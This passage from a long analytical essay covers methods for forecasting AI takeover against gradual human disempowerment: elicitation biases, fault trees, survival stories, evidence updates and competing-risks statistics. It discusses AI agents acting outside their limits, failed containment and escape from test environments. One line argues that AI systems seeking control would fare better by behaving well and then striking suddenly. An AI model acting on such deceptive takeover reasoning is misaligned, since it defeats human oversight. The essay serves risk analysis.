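### How the list changes the answers

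Psychologists would have predicted that the bottom-up total would be higher. *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) argues that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. They tend to give a higher probability to a description that spells out the possibilities than to one that leaves them implicit. In one experiment, participants attributed 18% of American deaths to cancer, 22% to heart attack and 33% to other natural causes, a total of 73%. Participants who judged natural causes as a single category said 58%.

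Expertise doesn't remove the effect. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995), 59 Stanford doctors read about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and the other half did the same with three more diagnoses on the list. "None of the above" averaged 50% on the short list, but the possibilities it covered added up to 69% on the long one. The probability given to gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%.

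A second experiment by Redelmeier and colleagues is closer to the AI problem. In Tel Aviv, 52 doctors read about a 67-year-old man with a heart attack, and each estimated the probability of one outcome. The average estimates were 14% for dying in the hospital, 26% for leaving it but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer. Only one of these outcomes can happen, yet the averages total 164%. Estimates could be similarly inflated if takeover specialists estimated takeover and economists estimated gradual disempowerment, because each group would consider one outcome in detail and the others only vaguely.

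The inflation disappeared when there were only two outcomes. Among 149 medical students who read the same case, half estimated the chance that the man would survive his hospital stay and half the chance that he would die. Their average estimates were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. This is a reason to ask about the total risk as a question with two outcomes, losing control or keeping it, although a sum near 100% doesn't make either estimate accurate.

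The probabilities people assign are also biased toward an even split over whatever events the analyst happened to list, as Fox and Clemen (2005) showed in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*. They suspect that people start by giving every listed event the same probability and then adjust too little. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* gives a weather example. Someone considering whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week may see two possibilities and start from one half, while someone considering whether the hottest day will be Sunday may compare seven days and start from one seventh.

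This could distort a forecast of which pathway comes first. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an expert believes the first loss has a 60% chance of being a takeover and a 40% chance of being gradual disempowerment, but each answer moves one fifth of the way from the expert's belief toward an equal share. With one entry for each pathway, the expert reports 58% and 42%. If the analyst splits gradual disempowerment into economic, political and cultural loss, the expert reports 53% for takeover and 47% for the three kinds of disempowerment together. The averages in the 2021 survey, between 15% and 25% for six categories, are not far from equal shares of 17% each. Those averages may reflect what respondents believed, but a drift toward equal shares would look the same.

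Splitting a category can also lower the probability people assign to it. *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment* (Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai) describes earlier research in which people considered death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from "a disease". The unusual examples seem to have displaced the common ones people would otherwise have thought of. In the paper's own four experiments, with 1,115 participants, people gave higher probabilities overall when the examples were varied than when they were similar. For instance, "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki or some other European city" brings more of Europe to mind than Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other city. A question about takeover "by nanotechnology or any other means" might therefore get a lower estimate than a question that names no method.

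An expert who has said both 10% and 21% shouldn't just average them. Redelmeier and colleagues suggest two explanations for the inflation: people reading a list may remember possibilities they had overlooked, or may pay more attention to ones they had already considered. The interviewer can ask which happened. If the expert had forgotten about power seizures when giving the 10%, the 10% should go up. If each pathway only seemed more vivid when considered alone, the yearly figures should come down. Counting possible futures out of 100 may also help, since Tversky and Koehler found less inflation when people estimated frequencies than probabilities. If the expert settles on 10%, multiplying all four bottom-up hazards by 0.46 gives that total without changing their order.

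### Fault trees

To build a fault tree, an expert starts with the failure and works backward through the conditions that could produce it. The expert joins these conditions with AND gates, where all of them must hold, or OR gates, where any one is enough. At an AND gate, the expert multiplies the probabilities of the conditions, each conditional on the ones before it.

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, built such a tree, called ASI-PATH, for AI that repeatedly improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. Six conditions must all hold for a catastrophe:

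- Superintelligence is possible by this route.
- Someone builds the AI that starts the process.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

The tree doesn't include probabilities. To use invented numbers, if each condition had an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that all of them hold would be 26%. At 50% each, it would be 1.6%. An expert who doesn't raise the later probabilities enough when assuming the earlier conditions hold will underestimate the total, which is the opposite of the risk with long lists.

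Uncertainty about the structure can matter more than uncertainty about the inputs. Barrett and Baum name four types of safety measure that developers could build into an AI before it starts improving itself, but they don't know whether one would be enough or all four are necessary, so they mark the gate "AND/OR?". If each measure had an independent 30% chance of failing (an invented input), the chance of safety failing would be 0.8% if one working measure were enough and 76% if all four had to work.

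ASI-PATH leaves out most of what is needed to forecast whether gradual disempowerment or sudden takeover comes first. It covers only self-improving AI that seizes control, and it gives no dates. Barrett and Baum also start from the assumption, which they call contestable, that losing control to a superintelligence is not in itself a catastrophe. A forecaster interested in takeover would have to make loss of control the top event in the fault tree.

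Gradual disempowerment would need its own fault tree, but it suits the format poorly. Fault trees branch in one direction, whereas the process Kulveit and colleagues describe loops between the economy, the state and culture. Chin has drawn separate pathway diagrams for sudden and gradual loss of control, and classifies the gradual risk as non-linear and involving many agents. The diagrams could serve as checklists for precursors, but Chin assigns no probabilities and analyzes each risk independently.

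### Survival stories

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne approach the problem by identifying four ways humanity could survive. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity could ban the research. If extremely powerful AI arrives anyway, its goals could keep it from destroying humanity, or people could reliably detect and disable any system whose goals would lead it to do so. Humanity is destroyed only if all four protections fail, so the probability of destruction is the product of the four failure probabilities, each conditional on the earlier failures.

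Small differences in the inputs compound. Someone who gives each layer a 50% chance of working gets a 6.25% risk of destruction. At 90% per layer the risk is 0.01%, and at 10% it is 66%. Cappelen and colleagues consider 90% too high because each story faces serious difficulties, and they conclude that the risk is at least about 5%. Their method is useful for showing how much confidence an optimistic estimate requires. For example, someone who is 80% sure that AI will never become extremely powerful still needs more than 75% confidence in the last two layers combined to keep the risk below 5%.

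Cappelen and colleagues consider a period of a few thousand years and deliberately set aside how the destruction happens, though they name gradual economic disempowerment as one possible means. They count a loss of autonomy as destruction, but not a mere loss of political control to AI. The four layers therefore produce a single total for several pathways, and that total excludes some futures in which people have permanently lost control.

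The third layer, AI with harmless goals, protects people from a takeover but not necessarily from gradual disempowerment, which can happen with AI that does exactly what its owners ask. In the 50% example, extremely powerful AI arrives in 25% of futures. It destroys humanity in 6.25%, and the method counts the remaining 18.75% as survival. If half of those ended in gradual disempowerment (an invented input), that would add 9.4%, more than the 6.25% risk of destruction that the method was designed to estimate. A forecaster who wants to use survival stories for both pathways should use a separate set of layers for each.

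### Which hazard the evidence of 2026 should move

New evidence should raise a hazard estimate only to the extent that it is more likely under a high hazard than under a low one. As an invented example, suppose a forecaster considers takeover hazards of 0.02 and 0.06 equally likely, for an average of 0.04. Evidence that is twice as likely under the higher hazard raises the average to 0.047, an increase of 17%. Even evidence that is five times as likely raises the average by only a third, to 0.053.

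METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Faster progress mainly affects the takeover hazard, and affects its timing more than its eventual height. If a takeover requires AI to pass some level of ability, AI would reach that level sooner. The near-term disempowerment hazard should rise less, because companies and ministries take years to reorganize around a new tool.

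A rival explanation is that well-specified tasks are the easiest to train for, so progress on them may overstate progress on the open-ended planning a takeover would require. The finding also concerns only one company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

To estimate the size of the update, suppose a forecaster had expected an annual takeover hazard of 0.02 for four years and 0.06 in the fifth (invented inputs), which gives a 13% chance of takeover over the five years. If the pace of progress doubles, the higher hazard arrives after two years and the chance rises to 20%. A forecaster who sees a 50% chance that the speed-up will last and extend to other tasks would move from 13% to about 16%, which is a substantial update for a single report.

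If people's influence depends on the economy needing their work, a fall in workers' share of income could be an early sign of gradual disempowerment. In December 2026, the International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* that American employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, putting 2026 on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929.

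But employees' share of income had been drifting down since around 1970, long before AI could do much of their work, and profits may have risen for reasons that have little to do with replacing people. Half is also a round number with no special significance, and even if the share fell by a percentage point every year, it would take about 30 years to reach the 20% used earlier as an example threshold. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a forecaster considers disempowerment hazards of 0.01 and 0.03 equally likely, and the fall is 1.2 times as likely under the higher one. The fall should then raise the forecaster's average estimate of the hazard by less than 5%. Several more years of decline, together with falling employment and a shrinking share of taxes from wages, would justify a larger increase.

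Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) is one of several disclosures in 2026 of AI agents acting outside their limits. These disclosures are relevant to the takeover hazard because they concern two conditions in Barrett and Baum's tree, that containment fails and that attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail. However, the number of incidents could also rise because companies run more agents, test them harder or report more openly. To tell these explanations apart, a forecaster would need the number of incidents per task, at a constant standard of reporting. Without that figure, it seems reasonable to treat the disclosures as 1.5 times as likely under the higher takeover hazard as under the lower one, which would raise the average hazard from 0.040 to 0.044.

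### Why near misses are weak evidence

The takeover hazard from misbehavior by real systems is the number of incidents per year multiplied by the probability that a given incident becomes permanent. Counting near misses helps estimate only the first factor, so these incidents change the forecast little.

Suppose there are 20 incidents in a year and people recover from all of them. By the rule of three, the probability that an incident becomes permanent is at most about 3/20, or 15%. Multiplying this by 20 incidents per year bounds the hazard at 3 per year, the same bound that a year with no incidents gives. The number of incidents always cancels out, so near misses can improve the estimate only if the forecaster has some other way of knowing how close each one came to becoming permanent.

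If asteroids of a certain size hit Earth with a probability of 0.004 per year, a century will most likely pass without a strike, and a count of strikes would then suggest too low a risk. Beard and colleagues explain that astronomers can correct this by also counting asteroids that pass close by, because geometry determines roughly what fraction of them will hit. Ignoring gravity, about one in 100 of the asteroids that come within ten Earth radii of the planet's center will hit it. Nobody knows the corresponding fraction for AI agents that escape a test environment, and it will probably change as the agents become more capable.

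Chin cites the flash crash of May 2010 as a precedent for gradual loss of control. Trading algorithms helped erase almost $1 trillion from the US stock market, which rebounded within half an hour. The crash is good evidence that automated systems can interact in ways nobody intended. But because the market recovered so quickly, it is weak evidence that people could permanently lose control of an economy.

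Near misses can lower the hazard if people react to them. Cappelen and colleagues imagine an AI system in 2030 that could destroy a small city. A safety technology stops it, so nobody feels the need to halt development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If the first system had destroyed the city, governments might have banned the research. Cappelen and colleagues want safety researchers to plan how to turn an accident, or a near accident, into support for a ban, though they don't conclude that people should let accidents happen. Before raising the takeover hazard after an incident, a forecaster should check whether governments and developers responded in ways that make the next one less dangerous.

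## What cannot be learned when the pathways are linked

The net probabilities in the main example, 48% for takeover and 49% for disempowerment, assume that the two pathways are independent. But the pathways may be linked. For instance, rapid AI progress could bring both forward, or the same weak governments could fail to prevent either. The true net probabilities could then be quite different, and no record of what happened, however long, would reveal the difference.

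### Two dates, one of them hidden

Statisticians often describe competing risks by imagining that every possible future has a date for each pathway, when that pathway would end human control if nothing else did so first. People see only the earlier date and the pathway it belongs to. If a future has a takeover date in 2034 and a disempowerment date in 2041, people see the takeover in 2034, and the disempowerment in 2041 never happens.

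These dates are *latent failure times*. The net probability of disempowerment by 2045 is the share of futures with a disempowerment date by 2045, including those where an earlier takeover keeps that date from being observed. The dates are positively linked if an early takeover date tends to go with an early disempowerment date, and negatively linked if it tends to go with a late one.

For any pair of linked hidden dates, an independent pair would produce exactly the same observations. Net probabilities are therefore not *identifiable*, meaning that no number of observations can determine them without untestable assumptions. The statistician David Cox noticed this problem around 1960, and *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* (Tsiatis, 1975) gave the best-known proof.

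To see why, suppose someone could observe a million futures. At each moment, they could measure the rates at which takeover and disempowerment occur among the futures where people still have control. Those rates, the two cause-specific hazards, contain everything there is to observe. The observer could then construct new futures by drawing a takeover date from the takeover hazard and, independently, a disempowerment date from the disempowerment hazard. Before either event happens, each has the same rate in the new futures as in the old ones, so the first events have the same pattern of dates and causes. The two sets differ only in when the other event would have happened, which nobody can observe.

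In symbols, let J(s, t) be the probability that the takeover date is later than s and the disempowerment date is later than t. The observed takeover hazard at time t is

h₁(t) = −∂ ln J(s, t)/∂s, evaluated at s = t.

In the independent pair, the takeover date is later than t with probability exp(−H₁(t)), where H₁ is the cumulative hazard as before. The disempowerment date follows the same construction with h₂.

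Tsiatis pointed out that researchers often assumed independence, calculated the death rates this implied, and reported with satisfaction that these agreed reasonably well with the data. This agreement was not evidence of independence, because an independent model can always reproduce the data.

### Tsiatis's example

Tsiatis illustrated the theorem with a formula chosen for its simplicity, without claiming that any real pair of diseases behaves this way. With invented inputs for AI, it is

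J(s, t) = exp(−as − bt − cst), where a = b = 0.02 and c = 0.0004.

Setting t to zero removes disempowerment and leaves exp(−0.02s), so takeover alone would have a constant hazard of 0.02 per year. The term with c links the two dates, so the observed hazard of each pathway is 0.02 + 0.0004t, which rises from 0.02 at the start to 0.032 in year 30. Two independent dates, each later than t with probability exp(−0.02t − 0.0002t²), have the same rising hazard and produce the same observations.

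| After 30 years | Linked dates | Independent dates |
|---|---|---|
| People still in control | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| Takeover first | 39.5% | 39.5% |
| Disempowerment first | 39.5% | 39.5% |
| Net probability of takeover | 45% | 54% |
| Net probability of disempowerment | 45% | 54% |

The two pathways are negatively linked in this example. Futures in which disempowerment has not occurred for a long time tend to be those with early takeover dates, so the takeover hazard among them is higher than it would be in a world without disempowerment. Someone who assumes the pathways are independent mistakes this selection effect for a rising danger and overestimates both net probabilities by nine percentage points. No observation could correct the mistake, because the first three rows of the table are identical.

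### What the link leaves alone

The probability that each pathway comes first doesn't depend on the hidden dates. In the main example, takeover comes first in 43% of futures, disempowerment in 30%, and neither happens in 27%, whether the dates are independent or linked in any way that produces the same hazards. *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data* draws a similar distinction in medicine. Doctors can still estimate the hazard of one event when a competing event removes patients from the study, but they can't infer from that estimate what would have happened if the competing event had been impossible.

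This holds only for a forecaster who starts with cause-specific hazards. One who starts with net probabilities needs to know how the pathways are linked to work out which comes first. Suppose a specialist in takeover and a specialist in disempowerment each give their own pathway a net probability of 45% over 30 years. If the pathways are independent, the probability of losing control is 70%. With the negative link in Tsiatis's formula, it is 79%. It could be as low as 45% if the same futures would suffer both, or as high as 90% if no future would. Combining published forecasts therefore often requires an assumption about the link that neither forecaster has stated.

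### Bounds on the net probability

A forecaster can put limits on the net probability without assuming anything about the link. In the main example, disempowerment comes first in 30% of futures, within the 30 years. In 27%, neither event happens in that time, so the disempowerment date falls later. In the other 43%, a takeover comes first, and disempowerment might otherwise have come the next day or centuries later. The net probability of disempowerment is therefore at least 30% and at most 30 + 43 = 73%.

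The same reasoning works for any pathway:

own cumulative incidence ≤ net probability ≤ total probability of all pathways.

A. V. Peterson published these bounds in 1976. Applied to takeover, they give a range of 43% to 73% instead of the single figure of 48%.

Bedford and Meilijson (1997), in *A Characterization of Marginal Distributions of (Possibly Dependent) Lifetime Variables*, worked out exactly which net probabilities are possible. Each pathway's net probability can fall anywhere within its range, regardless of the other's. Takeover could have a net probability near 43% and disempowerment near 73%, or takeover could be near 73% and disempowerment near 30%. So the same hazards are compatible with either pathway being the much larger danger on its own.

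However, the gap between a pathway's net probability and its cumulative incidence can never shrink over time. It counts futures in which the other pathway came first and this one would have followed, and a later date can only add such futures. Suppose a forecaster believes that disempowerment would have a 50% probability by year 15 in a world without takeovers. Its cumulative incidence by then is 14%, so the gap is 36 points. By year 30 the cumulative incidence is 30%, so the net probability must be at least 66%. Forecasts of 50% for year 15 and 55% for year 30 would therefore contradict the hazards in the example.

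Peterson's bounds are usually too wide to be very useful. In *Dependent competing risks and summary survival curves*, Slud and Rubinstein (1983) narrowed them by adding a judgment about one ratio. For disempowerment, the ratio compares two groups of futures in which disempowerment has not yet happened: those where the takeover date has already passed, and those where it is still ahead. The ratio is the disempowerment hazard in the first group divided by the hazard in the second.

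The ratio is easier to judge if we imagine that people somehow averted a takeover in 2034, and ask whether their society would afterwards be more or less prone to disempowerment than one that had not yet reached its takeover date. A ratio of 1 gives the same answer as assuming independence, and ratios of zero and infinity give Peterson's bounds. Slud and Rubinstein suggest a range such as one half to two, which is a fairly weak assumption. With the main example's hazards, this range gives the following results for year 30.

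| Pathway | Comes first | Net probability if independent | Net probability, ratio between ½ and 2 | Net probability, no assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 43% | 48% | 46–52% | 43–73% |
| Gradual disempowerment | 30% | 49% | 41–59% | 30–73% |

The range for takeover is narrow because disempowerment comes first in fewer futures, and mostly late in the period, which leaves less time for a hidden takeover date. The range for disempowerment is three times as wide. Even with this assumption, the forecaster can't tell which net probability is larger.

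Slud and Rubinstein tried their method on data from 167 men with advanced prostate cancer who had died of a heart attack, a stroke or a blood clot in the lung. They estimated what share would have gone 51 months without a fatal heart attack if the other two causes had not existed. The estimate was 31% assuming independence, 17% to 43% using Peterson's bounds, and 26% to 36% assuming a ratio between one half and two.

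Whether people assume that two risks are independent can affect how they judge a public policy. President Nixon declared war on cancer in 1971, and by 2000 the age-adjusted death rate from cancer was essentially the same as in the early 1970s, so many people called the war a failure. Over the same period, deaths from heart and circulatory disease fell dramatically. Honoré and Lleras-Muney (2006), in *Bounds in Competing Risks Models and the War on Cancer*, argue that this fall may partly explain the lack of progress on cancer deaths, because the two diseases probably share causes. Part of their evidence, listed in their supplement, is that smoking, obesity, heavy drinking and lack of exercise all affect the risk of certain cancers. They conclude that cancer and heart disease are not independent risks for an individual. If better heart treatment mainly saved people who were also prone to cancer,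 cancer deaths could stay level even while cancer treatment improved. Honoré and Lleras-Muney calculated bounds instead of assuming independence.

### A shared cause that nobody sees

A risk factor shared by takeover and disempowerment may be harder for a forecaster to observe than smoking. Suppose half of all possible worlds are fragile, perhaps because they have weak governments and careless AI developers, and the other half are robust. In this invented example, the yearly hazards are 0.06 for takeover and 0.03 for disempowerment in fragile worlds, and 0.01 and 0.005 in robust ones. Within each kind of world, the two dates are independent and neither pathway causes the other. The dates are still positively linked for a forecaster who doesn't know which kind of world this is, because an early takeover date would suggest a fragile world, where disempowerment also tends to come early.

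After 20 years, people still have control in 16.5% of the fragile worlds and 74.1% of the robust ones. So if 20 years pass without a failure, the probability that the world is fragile falls from 50% to 16.5/(16.5 + 74.1), or 18%. The forecaster's average hazard falls from 0.035 to 0.019 for takeover and from 0.0175 to just under 0.010 for disempowerment, even though no individual world has become safer, as in the earlier mixture of full-speed and slower development.

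The forecaster is right to lower the estimate, since 20 quiet years are evidence that the world is robust, but would be wrong to credit the decline to any safety policies governments introduced during those years. There is still an 18% chance that the world is fragile and as dangerous as it was on the first day.

Hidden causes can also lead to errors in first-arrival probabilities if the forecaster averages too early. The correct method is to calculate the probability for each kind of world and then average the results. Fragile worlds lose control within 20 years in 83% of cases and robust ones in 26%, so the overall probability is 55%. A forecaster who averaged the hazards at the start and held that average constant for 20 years would get 65%, because fragile worlds tend to lose control first, which lowers the average hazard among the worlds that remain.

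With this positive link, assuming that the pathways are independent makes the net probabilities too low, the opposite of the error in Tsiatis's example. Someone who observed the average hazards across many of these worlds and assumed independence would calculate a 23% net probability of disempowerment by year 20. The true figure is 27%, because takeovers remove mainly the fragile worlds, where disempowerment was also more likely.

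The error can be much larger. Slud and Rubinstein imagined a population of five equal groups with death rates from 1 to 5, and supposed that the groups with higher death rates also left the study sooner for other reasons. When 20% of the population would really have survived, the standard method gave an estimate of 31%. If the groups with the highest death rates instead stayed in the study longest, the estimate was 9%. But among the many cases they tried, they found significant errors only where the link was strong and the competing event removed a large share of the population. A forecaster who expects few losses of control before the horizon can therefore worry less about the link.

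A shared cause also changes how a forecaster should respond to news. Suppose an AI company conceals a serious accident, and such concealment is 1.5 times as likely in a fragile world as in a robust one. The probability of a fragile world then rises from 50% to 60%. The takeover hazard rises from 0.035 to 0.040, and the disempowerment hazard rises from 0.0175 to 0.020, even if the accident had nothing to do with gradual disempowerment. A forecaster who estimated the two hazards separately would miss the increase in the disempowerment hazard.

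### Reasons to expect a positive link

The speed of AI progress is the most obvious shared cause. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list five catastrophic risks, including a takeover by misaligned AI and the gradual transfer of power described by Kulveit and colleagues. They argue that a race between countries or companies would make such risks worse. If development goes twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to learn from AI systems at each level of ability before stronger ones arrive, which increases the risk of takeover. Racing also makes a gradual handover harder to stop, because legislation and public debate take time, and developers in a race have reasons to keep secret the work that the public needs to know about to debate it.

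Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the five risks as independent, meaning that they rest on substantially different assumptions, so refuting one leaves the others mostly intact. Risks that are independent in this sense can still tend to occur together, just as a dam and a bridge with unrelated weaknesses can fail in the same flood.

The speed of research probably affects takeover more than disempowerment, since companies and ministries take years to reorganize. Doubling that speed might halve the time to a takeover but shorten the time to disempowerment by much less. The link between the two would then be positive but weak.

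Weak institutions could be another shared cause. A government that gave in to the corporate lobbying that Kulveit and colleagues expect would struggle to reverse a handover. It would probably also struggle to make the same companies stop training a system that looked dangerous. This second claim goes beyond their argument, but it assumes only that a government too weak to regulate jobs is usually too weak to regulate AI laboratories. A government that ignored labor markets but treated rogue AI as a military threat might be an exception.

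### Reasons to expect a negative link

Skorburg's *Will AI Harm Us?* (October 2026) argues that AI's unreliability makes a takeover unlikely and a slower loss of control more likely. Every takeover scenario requires AI systems to carry out a long plan without a serious mistake, and their reliability has improved much more slowly than their abilities. On one test of real tax work, the best models answered correctly 78% of the time on a single attempt, but five times in a row only 29% of the time. On a test of realistic office projects, the leading model met every requirement in only 3% of tasks.

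Skorburg expects companies to respond to AI's unreliability by rebuilding human work around what AI can do reliably, and fears that this will be hard to reverse. If so, a long period of unreliable AI would mean late takeover and early disempowerment, so the two dates would be negatively correlated.

The part of this argument about takeover is stronger than the part about disempowerment. Skorburg cites interviews and surveys of teams that build AI agents, in which 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. This suggests that companies currently respond to unreliable AI by keeping people involved, which should delay disempowerment too. If they wait for reliable AI before handing over important decisions, greater reliability would bring both dates forward and the link would be positive. The disagreement is about whether companies mostly wait for better AI or reorganize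 around the AI they have. Skorburg also grants that the gap between ability and reliability won't last forever, so it could postpone a takeover by a few years without preventing one. A takeover might not need five correct answers in a row if the systems could make many attempts and recover from failures.

Successfully making AI obedient could also create a negative link. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note in *Against racing to AGI* that some AI risks may be anti-correlated. Learning that a takeover by misaligned AI is unrealistic may raise the probability that people will misuse AI catastrophically. *Misalignment or misuse?* treats this as a tradeoff that depends on context and needs empirical study, because definitions alone cannot establish it.

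Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's example of a negative link concerns people seizing power. The link may extend to gradual disempowerment, since companies and voters would presumably delegate more to AI they trusted, but that is a further claim with its own uncertainties. A lower takeover risk gives disempowerment more time to occur even if the pathways are not linked. With a negative link, whatever lowered the takeover risk would also raise the other pathway's hazard.

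These arguments don't cancel out, because they concern different causes. Over the next few years, a positive link seems more likely than a negative one. Speed and weak oversight plausibly affect both pathways now, while unreliability mainly shifts the date of a takeover and may shift that of disempowerment in the same direction. None of the sources measures the strength of these links. A forecaster could estimate both hazards in a few scenarios, such as fast and slow progress with obedient and disobedient AI, and work out the direction of the link from those estimates instead of assuming it.

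### What would make the link measurable

Statisticians have found several ways around the Cox–Tsiatis result, all of which add information or assumptions. Heckman and Honoré (1989), in *The identifiability of the competing risks model*, used covariates, which are measured characteristics that differ from one case to another, such as a patient's blood pressure. In the simplest version, each characteristic multiplies the hazard of a disease by a fixed factor, and the factors differ between diseases. Heckman and Taber, in *Econometric mixture models and more general models for unobservables in duration analysis*, outline the proof, which has three steps:

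1. At the very start of a study, nobody has died yet, so no deaths have distorted the comparison between groups. The ratio of the groups' early death rates from each disease shows how strongly the characteristic affects it.
2. The researchers then compare how many people are alive on one later date in groups with every combination of high and low risks. The pattern shows how the hidden dates are linked.
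3. In groups where one disease has almost no chance of killing anyone, the deaths from the other disease show its net probability directly.

The third step shows why covariates help, since a group with almost no heart disease is close to the hypothetical world that a net probability describes. But the full proof requires the factors to range from almost zero to extremely large values, and few real characteristics vary that much.

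Akhmedov (2026), in *Refutable Exclusion Restrictions in Competing Risks with Categorical Covariates*, shows how to determine the strength of the link between two risks using only two yes-or-no characteristics, as long as one affects only the first risk and the other only the second. The researcher assumes a general mathematical form for the link, and the survival rates in the four groups defined by the characteristics then determine its strength. The method works poorly when either characteristic has little effect. Akhmedov also shows that data can sometimes refute a whole package of such assumptions, although the refutation doesn't reveal which of them was wrong. A few months earlier, Shih, Lo and Wilke (2026), in *Nonparametric regression with dependent censoring or competing risks*, had stated that any assumption strong enough to give more informative results is untestable.

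Shih and colleagues estimate a more limited quantity under weaker assumptions. If two characteristics affect only one of the risks, their method can find the ratio of the two effects on that risk without any knowledge of how the risks are linked. In medicine, this might show that one habit raises the risk of a disease twice as much as another, but it would not give the net probability of the disease.

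Another approach is to assume the link outright by specifying a *copula*, a formula that joins two separate probability distributions into a joint one. It describes how strongly the dates move together, and whether they do so mainly at early or late dates, without changing the net probability of either pathway. In 1995 Zheng and Klein proved that researchers who know the copula can work out the net probabilities from ordinary competing-risks data. Volf, in *On competing risks and problem of identification*, recounts this result and calls it unrealistic to suppose that the copula is known. *Max-Stable Survival Copulas under Dependent Censoring* (2026) similarly says that such assumptions concern hidden dates and generally can't be tested directly with observed data.

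### What a forecaster can use with one world and no events

Covariates can't identify the link in an AI forecast. A rule on guarding AI systems against theft might affect only takeover, and a guarantee of human jobs in government might affect only disempowerment. But Akhmedov's method would need many losses of control in four groups of worlds, and there is only one world, where neither event has happened. Countries can't stand in for separate worlds, because a takeover that began in one country could end human control in all of them. Historical cases, such as states that lost their independence either by conquest or by slow absorption into a neighbor, could in principle supply enough events. A forecaster could learn from them how those two dangers were linked for states, but would still have to guess whether the link is similar for AI.

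A copula can be used only as an assumption, and few experts could say whether the correlation between two hidden dates is 0.3 or 0.6. Shih and colleagues point out that a copula is an alternative way of writing a model in which hidden characteristics affect both risks. Such a shared-cause model is easier to discuss, because an expert can say how likely AI progress is to stay fast and what the two hazards would be if it did, and those answers already imply a link between the dates.

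A forecaster can always calculate bounds from the hazards alone. The bounds don't account for errors in the hazards, which are judgments here. Even if every hazard in the main example is exactly right, the figure for disempowerment could be anywhere from 30% to 73%.

The most practical approach is therefore to calculate the probability that each outcome comes first within a few named kinds of world, average the results, and give net probabilities only as a range. For the ratio that Slud and Rubinstein propose, one half to two is a reasonable default range, provided the forecaster explains it and is willing to widen it. A forecaster who thinks a society that had barely escaped a takeover would be five times as careful about delegating to AI should use a lower limit of one fifth.

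Tsiatis recommended studying how diseases interact, because he did not think better mathematics for hidden dates would be enough. He quoted an earlier statistician who had asked whether people with heart disease are more likely to die of pneumonia than people without it. Doctors can answer this from ordinary records, because the heart disease comes first and the patient is still alive to be observed. The corresponding question for AI is whether people who have lost some influence, but could still regain it, are more vulnerable to a takeover.

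## When gradual loss of influence makes takeover more likely

If a partial loss of influence makes people more vulnerable to a takeover, a simple race between the two pathways is the wrong model, because in a race gradual disempowerment can affect takeover only by finishing first. For example, people might hand over half of their institutions to AI systems by 2032 and still be able to take them back, then lose everything in a 2036 takeover that would have failed if they had kept those institutions.

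### Why dependence could raise or lower the risk

The idea dates back at least to Christiano's 2019 essay, *What failure looks like*, which predicts that slow loss and sudden breakdown "will interact with each other". The Kulveit et al. co-author who values the topic partly because of takeover risk compared the effect to that of a race between AI developers, but considered it more general. The co-author also admitted that the paper does not work out the connection in much detail.

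Some writers on existential risk use the term "disempowerment spiral" for a threat that weakens the people who would have to respond to it. For example, a criminal gang that bribes the police and frightens witnesses makes its next crime harder to punish. Dependence on AI could weaken people's ability to notice a threat, agree on a response and carry it out. Officials who rely on AI for information might not notice that something was wrong. If AI systems ran the power grid and much of the army, they would have less left to seize, shutting them down would be disruptive, and fewer soldiers would be in a position to refuse an order.

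The opposite could happen if people see their dependence and react. Jedlička finds this resistance missing from gradual scenarios. People respond to what they believe is happening, as when customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause the failure. A widespread belief that AI was taking over could therefore provoke a backlash well before any permanent loss. One critic of gradual scenarios drew a similar lesson from the September 11 attacks, since few people took airport security seriously beforehand but governments reacted very strongly afterwards. On this view, AI systems seeking control would do better to behave well and then strike suddenly than to expand their power in public.

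Both effects could occur at different times. A correction is most likely while dependence is recent and its harms are obvious. It is less likely under the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, where crime may fall and public services may improve. They warn that this could undermine the ways society usually corrects its course. Attempting a correction could also be dangerous if it prompted AI systems to act before they lost their access.

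In his essay, Christiano expected faster progress to make broad deployment of AI less likely, so a very fast takeover might happen before people had come to depend on AI.

### The illness-death model

A standard way to represent an event that may lead to another in medical statistics is a *multi-state model*. A patient moves between defined conditions, called states, and each possible move has its own rate. Some states are *absorbing*, meaning that nobody leaves them. *An Overview and Recent Developments in the Analysis of Multistate Processes* (Gorfine, Cook and colleagues, 2025) reviews these models. The race in the main example is a multi-state model with one starting state and two absorbing ones.

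In the *illness-death model*, healthy people can fall ill or die, and ill people can die at a different rate from healthy people. *Marginal Structural Illness-Death Models for Semi-Competing Risks Data* (Zhang, Ying and colleagues, 2022) uses the model to study aging among men of Japanese ancestry in Hawaii. A man could die with or without first developing cognitive impairment, but he could not develop it after death. Statisticians call events related in this way *semi-competing risks*.

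Partial dependence and takeover are semi-competing risks in the same sense. People can become dependent on AI and then suffer a takeover, but after a takeover they have no control left to hand over. Takeover and locked-in disempowerment remain ordinary competing risks.

An AI version needs four states. Two are locked-in disempowerment and takeover, the permanent losses already defined. The other two are:

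- **Human control:** people can change the direction of their main institutions without great difficulty.
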